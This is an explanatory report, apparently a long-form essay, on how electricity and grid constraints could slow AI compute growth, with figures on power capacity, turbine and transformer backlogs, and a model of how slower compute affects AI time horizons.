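# What an electricity shortage would mean for AI timelines, takeoff and safety strategy

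## How electricity limits AI computing

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that draw electricity day and night. A power constraint exists when electricity, rather than chips or money, limits how fast AI computing can grow. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that the power AI data centers require has roughly doubled each year. Power plants and grid connections, however, take years to build. Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by using more computing, so an electricity shortage could change when very capable systems arrive and how long governments and researchers have to prepare for them.

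### From the power plant to the chip

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Data centers are limited mostly by how many gigawatts the grid can supply at once, not by the total energy a country produces in a year, because the grid has to meet every customer's demand at the same instant, including on the hottest afternoon of the summer.

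Power plants cannot always deliver their rated output when demand peaks. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the rated capacity of American plants at 1,318 GW, which is 172 GW more than in 2010. When PJM, the largest American grid operator, plans for peak demand, it counts on 95 percent of rated capacity from nuclear plants, 84 percent from coal, 78 percent from gas, 34 percent from onshore wind and 13 percent from solar. When CSIS applied these factors to the whole country, the growth since 2010 disappeared, because wind and solar had replaced coal. The adjustment is rough, since each operator uses its own factors.

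High-voltage lines carry electricity to the regions that use it. When a line is full, the grid operator has to run plants close to the customers, even if cheaper ones are available at the other end of the line. This congestion and similar inefficiencies added $11.5 billion to American power costs in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

A large new user or a new power plant also needs interconnection, the process and equipment that join it to the grid. The operator first simulates the grid at peak demand with the project connected, looks for parts that would overload, and quotes a price for upgrading them. If the developer accepts, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes again. Then the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building. Operators take requests in order of arrival, and when one developer withdraws,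 they may have to redo the studies of projects further back. The median wait for a power plant's connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Data centers wait in a similar queue. In Texas, data centers totalling 143.5 GW were seeking a connection in October 2025, on a grid whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Many of these projects will never be built. Across the country, developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they made since 2000.

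Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that a data center's chips use only about 40 percent of its power. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, power distribution and cooling, so a site without enough cooling cannot run all its chips even if its grid connection is large enough. Chips can also sit in storage because no building with power is available. CSIS reported in 2025 that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

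### Scarce generation and scarce connections

Analysts disagree about whether the United States has too little generating capacity for its data centers or is only too slow to connect them to the grid. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers and that the connection backlog is delaying them. CSIS argues that the country has effectively no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of dependable generation in the same planning region.

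These claims concern different hours of the year, so they conflict less than they seem to. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of extreme demand, and in Texas 42 percent of capacity went unused half the time in 2024. A data center that cuts its consumption at peak times can use that idle capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid would have room for 76 GW of data centers if they gave up 0.25 percent of their annual consumption by partly shutting down at the peaks, but concedes that they would already do so if it were easy. CSIS's accounting applies to data centers that need full power at every hour. Works in Progress also reports that PJM failed in 2025 to buy enough future capacity for its projected demand, and that the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. This suggests that scarce grid connections explain the limits on data centers better in the mid-2020s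 than they will at the end of the decade, when generating capacity may also be short.

How long a shortage would last depends on its kind. Grid operators can shorten a connection queue by changing its rules, and developers can bypass it with on-site power, generated at the data center. When the AI company xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt) from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. If generation itself is scarce, companies have to build more of it, and turbine makers already have orders stretching past 2028.

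A local shortage may not show up in national totals. Data centers consume only around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places. CSIS found waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster.

### How power becomes compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available for AI. Because chips differ, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100. An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. Including cooling and everything else, Epoch AI allows 1,750 watts per H100, or 2.5 times the chip's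 own draw. A one-gigawatt data center could therefore run about 570,000 H100s.

Newer chips perform more operations with each watt, so compute can grow faster than power:

*growth in compute = growth in power × growth in compute per watt*

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed that its power capacity rose from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the same year, a factor of 4.5. Better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.4. These figures illustrate the identity but don't test it, because Epoch AI calculated the compute from the power and an assumed mix of chips.

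The chips' specifications are better evidence for the 1.4 figure. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years, and Epoch AI still uses that rate. At the largest single sites, record compute has doubled every seven months and record power every ten, which also implies that efficiency grows about 1.4 times a year.

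Epoch AI estimates that powering every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. This is an upper estimate of actual use because it assumes all the chips run at full power at once. The chips amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at perhaps 16 million if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

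The stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the latest annual growth at 2.6 times. Sales of new capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant, and the figures do not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If compute grows 2.6 times a year and compute per watt grows 1.4 times, power must be growing almost 1.9 times.

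### Three cases of shortage

The rest of this discussion uses three of the forms a shortage could take. With late power, new supply arrives a year or two behind schedule, and then the old trend resumes. With slower growth, power keeps growing but at a lower rate, here by a factor of 1.3 a year. Under a fixed ceiling, total power for AI stops growing. The table shows each case, calculated from the growth identity, with late power treated as two years without new supply.

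| Case | Growth in power per year | Growth in compute per year | Compute after four years | Time to ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 1.9× | 2.6× | 46× | 2.4 years |
| Late power | none for two years, then 1.9× | 1.4×, then 2.6× | 13× | 3.7 years |
| Slower growth | 1.3× | 1.8× | 11× | just under 4 years |
| Fixed ceiling | none | 1.4× | 3.8× | 6.8 years |

Two years without new power would set compute back by only about 1.3 years, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. After four years, compute would look almost the same whether power had been delayed or growth had slowed, so an observer in the middle of a shortage could easily mistake one for the other. After eight years, there would be five times as much compute after a delay as with slower growth.

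The growth rates are illustrative, but the slower one is close to an official projection. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centers will triple their electricity use by 2030. Counted from 2025, that is growth by a factor of about 1.25 a year.

A delay in power supply could also end abruptly. If developers kept buying chips during the delay and all the missing power then arrived at once, compute would jump back toward its old trend. The idle chips would be a compute overhang, meaning unused potential that lets capability jump suddenly once a constraint is lifted.

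Under a fixed power ceiling, compute grows only if operators keep replacing old chips with new ones. The first round of replacement brings an extra, one-time gain, because the average chip in service is less efficient than the newest. The chips sold by the end of 2025 provide about 0.67 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. xAI's newer Memphis site, Colossus 2, provides about 1.6 million per gigawatt, based on 1.5 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*) and about 0.95 GW of power (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). That is 2.4 times as many, but the site's power figure leaves out cooling, so the true advantage is smaller, perhaps a doubling. Once operators have replaced the old chips, compute can grow only as fast as new chips become more efficient. That improvement also has a physical limit, which Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency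 of CMOS Microprocessors* models for the present type of chip.

These rates describe the world total. A single company can grow faster by taking a larger share, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. A slowdown would not prove that power was the cause, because money could run out first. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

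### What compute is for, and what software adds

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model. Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ operations, which the one-gigawatt site described above would finish in about a day at its rated speed, though it would take longer in practice. Experimental compute tests research ideas, for instance by training two small models that differ in one design choice and comparing them. Inference compute runs finished models, as when a chatbot answers a question.

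In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development, which covers training and experiments, and about half for inference. Final training runs made up less than a quarter of research spending at the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures. A developer short of power could therefore protect its next big training run by cutting other uses of compute, but it would face a harder choice between running experiments and serving paying customers. Rated compute understates what inference can deliver. Compute capacity grew 2.6 times, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times on Epoch AI's index.

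Algorithmic progress is software improvement that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a model that needed 30,000 chips last year needs 10,000 today, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of this gain for language models, all roughly 3 to 4 times a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a best guess of 6.3 times a year, with gains of about 3 times a year on tests of general text and knowledge and more than 10 times a year in mathematics and coding.

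Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these software gains. With software improving threefold each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 7.8 a year on the present trend and 4.2 under a fixed ceiling. The second figure holds only if software progress does not slow when hardware growth does.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Someone who expects AI to match the best human researchers by 2030 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2045. Many timelines refer to transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To track nearer-term progress, researchers often use an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds at about half of the tasks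 that take a skilled person four hours.

Takeoff is the period in which AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff lasting six months would be fast, and one lasting twenty years would be slow. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace with little or no growth in hardware, so a limit on electricity would not prevent it.

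### Where the views divide

The first disagreement is over whether electricity will limit AI at all. Energy costs little compared with chips, so developers may pay for turbines, batteries or whatever gets a site running. Others doubt this because power plants and grid connections take years to complete.

An electricity shortage's effect on AI timelines would depend on how much compute it takes to find new algorithms. If researchers need ever more compute for experiments, a shortage would slow progress in software as well as hardware. But it might delay takeoff very little if AI systems can find new algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. A shortage could also limit how many copies of the best models can run at once while leaving the models almost as capable, which would matter more for the economy than for frontier research. It would hurt some companies and countries more than others because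 access to electricity varies.

Governments might use scarce electricity as leverage, offering it in return for safety commitments or withholding it to slow AI down. Whether either would help depends on how much warning construction gives, whether anyone would use the extra time to make AI safer, and whether developers forced to use less electricity would find methods that make dangerous capabilities available to many more people.

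## The view that developers would find the power and lose little time

Some analysts expect an electricity shortage to raise AI developers' costs and delay them by a few months, but not years. The fullest statement of this view is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). It argues that American electricity supply has grown slowly for decades because Americans did not want much more, not because the country can no longer build power plants, as many people conclude when they see how fast China's supply has grown. If supply had fallen short of demand, prices should have risen, but after inflation they have stayed roughly flat for twenty years. The United States may therefore have easy ways to add power that it has had no reason to try.

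Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, and tests its argument against 100 GW. Meeting that demand would require the country's power capacity to grow by 2 to 3 percent a year, which last happened around the 1980s.

### What expensive electricity would add to the bill

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $35 billion to build according to the broker Bernstein, and $50 to 60 billion according to Nvidia (Investing.com, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). To compare this cost with an electricity bill, Epoch AI spread it over the life of the buildings and chips and added the running costs. The total came to $8.5 billion a year for a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment.

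Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71 percent of its rated power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly bill is then:

*1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion*

That is about 7 percent of the total, so even a large rise in the price of electricity changes the total little.

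| Electricity price | Yearly electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cents per kWh | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | none |
| Twice as much | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| Three times as much | $1.77 billion | $9.7 billion | 14% |

Waiting for power can cost far more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares grid connections, on-site gas plants and off-grid solar with batteries at more than 4,000 American locations. It adds the value of the computing lost before the power arrives to the cost of electricity, using an H100's rental price of $2.40 an hour. It allows 24 months for solar, about four years for gas and between two and a half and five years for the grid. Solar is rarely the cheapest source per kilowatt-hour, but counting the lost computing makes it the best choice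 in 85 percent of locations. That share falls to about 55 percent when the paper assumes that gas plants can start in three years.

A site with 100,000 chips loses about $2.1 billion of computing for each year it waits for power. Off-grid solar in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the study, a little over three times Epoch AI's grid price, and would add roughly $150 million a year to the site's bill. Starting one year earlier would cover the extra electricity cost for about 14 years. The $2.1 billion estimate is probably too high, because it is based on chips that are already bought and sitting idle. A developer that knows its power will be late can postpone the purchase and get better chips for the same money.

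Building a private power plant is also affordable on this scale. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment and pays for itself in 20 days, because a gigawatt serving AI customers can bring in $100 billion a year. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on such projects. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the data company Cleanview, puts revenue at only $10 to 12 billion. Thomas's figure matches what Microsoft agreed to pay to rent a data center, while the $100 billion figure is what a model's developer might charge its own customers. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, divided by its estimated capacity a few months before, including compute used for research, comes to about $20 billion per gigawatt. Even at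 the lowest of these figures, about six months of revenue would cover the plant.

### Ways round the grid

Waiting for power delays a data center only if everything else is ready first. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, so a power source that takes two years barely delays a new project.

Gas supplies most on-site power today. Epoch AI added up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three largest turbine makers, and got more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. American customers provided about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 percent of Siemens Energy's. At those shares, 200 GW of turbines would give the United States between 32 and 64 GW of dependable power for all uses, after the usual discount of about a fifth for peak demand. AI companies could outbid other buyers for much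 of it. Small turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and large, efficient plants take 36 to 48 months.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Thomas found only about 2 GW of this equipment in operation in mid-2026, and expects about 3 GW by the end of the year and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The nonprofit Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW of planned gas plants at data centers, but its analyst Jenny Martos said in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) that it was almost impossible to guess which would be built.

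xAI has shown how fast on-site gas can start. It switched on its first Memphis data center about four months after starting work. At its second, it installed 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, a stage that took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their own site, according to SemiAnalysis. xAI put the second site's power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, which let temporary turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. These two sites held three quarters of the country's operating on-site capacity in mid-2026, so the record rests largely on one company and on unusually permissive rules.

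Solar power could grow without new factories, since American panel makers can already produce more than the country installs. The country installed 40 GW in 2024. Five years at that rate would add 200 GW of panels, which Epoch AI estimates could power 40 GW of data centers, because the sun does not always shine. A site with its own panels, batteries and some backup gas could skip the connection queue and start in about two years. But at Epoch AI's ratios, a one-gigawatt data center would need about 150 square kilometers of panels. Weather could also make the power expensive. Newkirk and colleagues found that costs depend more on the longest cloudy stretch than on average sunshine, so off-grid solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California. Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data center that planned to run mainly on solar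 power.

Flexible demand needs the least construction. The 76 GW estimate mentioned earlier comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, and assumes cuts during about 85 hours of the year. If data centers gave up 0.5 percent of their annual consumption, the grid would have room for nearly 100 GW, and the cuts would still last less than three hours on average, according to Mother Jones (2025). At 1 percent, it would have room for 126 GW. Losing 0.25 percent of a year's computing would cost the site Epoch AI modeled only about $21 million. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried them at a scale close to 100 GW, and large technology companies opposed a version that PJM might have made compulsory.

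Developers can also build beside an existing power plant and use its output directly. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) lists about 2.9 GW of these projects in Texas. The largest, a 1.2 GW Amazon site next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, will reach full power only by 2032. This option is small because it takes electricity away from other customers. The first two sites that Texas approved must return the plants' full output to the grid within 30 minutes of a request from the grid operator.

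| Source of power | Possible American capacity by about 2030 | Time to power | Delay beyond a two-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 32–64 GW, shared with large gas plants | 18–24 months | none |
| Large gas plants | see above | 36–48 months | 1–2 years |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | 40 GW at 2024 installation rates | about 24 months | little or none |
| Flexible demand | 76–126 GW | depends on agreement with the utility | unclear |
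| Sites beside existing plants | 2.9 GW listed in Texas | varies, some as late as 2032 | varies |
| Ordinary grid connection | not estimated | 2.5–5 years | 0.5–3 years |

The low estimates for gas, solar and flexible demand add up to almost 150 GW. Half of that would nearly meet the top of Epoch AI's forecast for 2030. But demand could be much higher. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030 alone. They still expect developers to find the power, with on-site plants supplying well over half of new data centers from 2028.

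### The objection about turbines and transformers

A site that avoids the grid still needs much of the same equipment. Gas plants need turbines, and almost any gigawatt site needs transformers and switchgear to distribute power among its buildings. Buyers wait years for this equipment. Paying extra may not help much, because if factories are full, the developer only takes another buyer's place in the queue.

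AI companies may be able to get enough power equipment by taking other buyers' places in line. Bernstein attributes about 6 percent of a data center's capital cost to generators and turbines and 5 percent to transformers, so paying double for all of them would raise the capital cost by about 11 percent. Few utilities or factories could afford to pay double. Holbrook and colleagues describe a resale market where one buyer paid 16 percent above the original price for a turbine with an earlier delivery date, or 46 percent with all costs included.

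Developers are also buying equipment that utilities rarely want, such as piston engines and fuel cells. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. INNIO, which makes gas engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each.

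Transformers are harder to replace. Epoch AI argues that off-grid power and flexible demand avoid the new lines and transformers that a grid connection requires, and that manufacturers can expand in the longer run. But off-grid power does not by itself remove the need for transformers inside the site, and Holbrook and colleagues think the main constraint is shifting from generators to this kind of equipment. The solar design that Newkirk and colleagues favor runs the whole site on direct current, which avoids much of the usual electrical equipment, but some of the safety devices it needs are not yet on the market.

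### A larger share of the world's compute

The leading developers could also outbid other users for chips that already have power, rather than wait for new power plants. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, cloud services and social media recommendation systems. The chips would not all have to be in one place if a developer could spread its work over several sites.

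Suppose the three companies raised their share threefold, from 25 to 75 percent. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If all three wanted to keep up that pace while world compute grew by a factor of *g* each year, the larger share would last for:

*years = ln 3 ÷ ln (4 ÷ g)*

| World compute | Growth per year | Years of fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rate | 3× | 3.8 |
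| Present trend | 2.6× | 2.6 |
| Slower growth in power | 1.8× | 1.4 |
| Fixed ceiling on power | 1.4× | 1.0 |

If new power stopped arriving, the buffer would last about a year. It is shrinking even without a shortage, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already growing faster than the industry. If the current trend continued, the three companies would use it up by the middle of 2028, and a shortage that began then would slow them as much as it slowed everyone else.

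Not all of this compute is for sale, either. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's total and have their own frontier models to train. Anthropic has rented an entire data center from xAI, but that only moves compute from one leading developer to another. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026, a sign that spare capacity was already scarce.

### How long the delay would be

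Epoch AI concludes that power problems will add "months — but not years" to construction times. If chips kept improving at the rate given earlier, six months without new power would set world compute back by about four months, and a year would set it back by about eight.

Reports of delays are common, but the extent of the delays is disputed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the data firm Sightline Climate warned in February 2026 that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rejects a similar claim about American projects.

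Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, shows how a delay of months can grow. Its gas pipeline was due in August 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027, eight or nine months late, and full power only in mid-2028. The state's supreme court has also halted the project's air-permit proceedings.

If delays of six months to a year were typical, a shortage would push AI timelines back by four to eight months. The leading developers might lose no time during the first year, as long as they could still take compute from others.

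## The view that a power shortage would delay advanced AI by years

Other analysts expect an electricity shortage to last for years. They doubt that AI companies can end it quickly by spending more, because factories cannot make enough turbines and transformers. Some researchers also argue that finding better algorithms takes more and more compute. If so, a shortage would slow progress in AI software as well as hardware, leaving developers no other route to fast progress.

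### Waits for turbines and transformers

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. At the same growth rate, they would reach 500 GW in 2035 and use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, doubts that manufacturers could keep up. Large gas turbines commonly take more than five years to arrive. High-voltage transformers, which change the voltage where a power line meets a power plant or a large user, have recently taken five years or more.

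Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, also puts the wait for large turbines at more than five years, and for small ones at 18 to 36 months. His figure for large turbines is higher than the three to four years quoted earlier for large plants, partly because manufacturers' backlogs differ. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in mid-2026 and was shipping 6 GW a quarter (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). At that rate it would clear the backlog in just under three years, and it quotes lead times of three years or more. GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract in October, including reservations, and had shipped 5 GW in the previous quarter (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). At that rate it would need six years to deliver all of it, and it has begun selling delivery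 slots for 2032.

Estimates for transformers vary even more. Figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for spring 2025 show average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid, according to RTO Insider's *Transform the physical energy system to unleash its digital transition*. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, cites PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Horton's five years is therefore at the top of the range and may apply only to the largest units. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies of transformers and similar equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 and to become acutely short by 2030, according to Trapnell (2026) in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*.

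Horton accepts that solar panels and batteries could power a 100-megawatt site without the grid, but argues that a private network for a gigawatt site needs the same made-to-order transformers as the grid. The direct-current solar design described earlier would avoid some of this equipment.

Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that AI companies can still outbid utilities. About a fifth of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centers, so AI companies could displace many other orders. But if data centers now receive a fifth of all new turbines, and their demand grows by a factor of 1.9 each year while factory output stays the same, they would be taking every new turbine in about two and a half years.

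### The fear of overcapacity

Rising prices should persuade manufacturers to build more factories. GE Vernova expects to charge about 50 percent more per kilowatt for 2026 orders than for 2025 orders. But manufacturers remember the last boom. Horton recounts that American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but the demand they had built for disappeared. In 2005 ABB, then one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and laid off a tenth of its transformer staff, and its chief executive blamed overcapacity. The current boom looks similar. According to S&P Global, gas turbine orders in 2025 were the highest since 2000.

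Andreas Schierenbeck, the head of the largest transformer maker, Hitachi Energy, told McDonnell (2026) in *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* that "nobody wants to overinvest." Hitachi adds capacity only when customers have committed to buying the output. It has planned $1 billion of new American factories on those terms, but Schierenbeck thinks this is probably not enough to close the gap.

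Fear of overcapacity seems to slow expansion without stopping it. Schierenbeck has also dismissed the idea that the industry will soon have too much capacity, according to the NZ Herald. Noble points out that the dot-com boom concentrated turbine demand in a single sector, while today's orders also come from industry, electrification and utilities replacing old plants. Penrod (2026) reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* that Siemens Energy plans to make 50 percent more transformers by 2030, and that its executives think high turbine demand could last through 2035. The three largest turbine makers are all expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, according to Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*.

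Even manufacturers willing to expand need time. Wood Mackenzie, cited by Utility Dive, attributes the delay to shortages of specialized workers and of parts for the hottest section of the turbine. Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers of these parts too quickly could reduce the parts' quality and lifespan. New factories would therefore help more in the early 2030s than in a shortage that began in 2027 or 2028. Horton concludes that AI companies need to invest now in the equipment they will want in the 2030s. Otherwise, growth in American AI will slow without anyone having decided that it should, unless the country chooses to stop training more capable models.

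### Goldman Sachs's forecasts

Jason Tofsky, a Goldman Sachs banker who finances data centers, wrote that "power is probably the forever bottleneck" in a report the bank released in October 2026. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) summarizes the report's finding that developers had canceled or significantly delayed 86 projects since January. Local opposition played a direct part in 76 of them, so more turbines would not have saved most of these projects.

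Goldman expects data centers worldwide to need 170 percent more power in 2030 than in 2025, which is growth of about 1.2 times a year. That figure covers all data centers, and the ones that run AI are probably growing faster. A month later the bank wrote that the United States could add 52 GW of data center capacity in 2028 alone, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). But if the roughly 30 GW needed for the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 kept growing 1.9 times a year, AI would need almost 100 GW of new power worldwide in 2028. Goldman's forecasts therefore fit slower growth in AI's power use better than a fixed ceiling on it.

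### Lead times that grow with the size of the project

Epoch AI expects power problems to add only months to construction, but it argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that compute growth will slow as AI projects get larger and take longer to build. Power plants are only one source of delay. A company that can rent a few thousand chips immediately may have to wait for new chip factories if it needs millions.

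| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

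Investors are unlikely to spend a trillion dollars at once, because nobody knows what the resulting AI will earn. They will probably fund one larger project, see how much it earns, and then decide on the next. When each project takes longer, the evidence for the next decision also arrives later.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. That growth amounts to 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding the extra lead time once would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate and gets a date of about 2035, which implies growth of about 1.5 times a year over the decade.

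The size of this delay is uncertain. In its closing caveat, Epoch AI mentions eight months of added lead time for each tenfold increase, not a year, and says it could be as little as four months. Electricity accounts for only part of the delay, since chip factories have the longest lead times. Developers could put off the effect on their largest models for a year or two by giving training a bigger share of their compute. OpenAI showed no sign of a slowdown in 2025, when its power capacity roughly tripled.

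### From slower compute to slower progress

A slowdown in compute delays AI by more if it also slows the software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a mathematical model of this effect. They measured capability by the time horizon at 50 percent success, using data from METR, an organization that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. The model has four quantities:

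- *Y*, the time horizon
- *C*, training compute
- *E*, experimental compute
- *A*, algorithmic efficiency

The time horizon depends only on effective compute, *A × C*, through some function *F*:

*Y = F(A × C)*

Algorithmic efficiency improves through research. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation and make experimental compute its only input:

*rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

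The number λ measures how strongly extra experimental compute speeds up research. The number β, which is greater than zero, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

*growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β*

More experiments raise this growth rate, and past discoveries lower it. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and the growth rate stops changing. This happens when λ times the growth of *E* equals β times the growth of *A*, so that:

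*growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E*

If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would fade toward zero, because researchers would face ever harder problems with the same number of experiments.

The next step converts these gains into a longer time horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Then:

*growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)*

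Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into one:

*growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute*

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. The ratio between those rates was therefore roughly constant too, so *F* is a power law over this range. If *F* remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the rate doubles how long each doubling takes.

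Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95. Together, these give a multiplier of about 0.9. This agrees with OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

The model conflicts with the earlier calculation for a fixed ceiling, in which software kept improving threefold and effective compute grew 4.2-fold each year. If software progress slowed in proportion to compute, software would improve only about 1.5-fold each year, and effective compute would only double.

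### A test on Llama and Qwen models

The equations predict that, for models using the same algorithms, each doubling of training compute will multiply the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but were trained in nearly the same way. For Llama, the researchers ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

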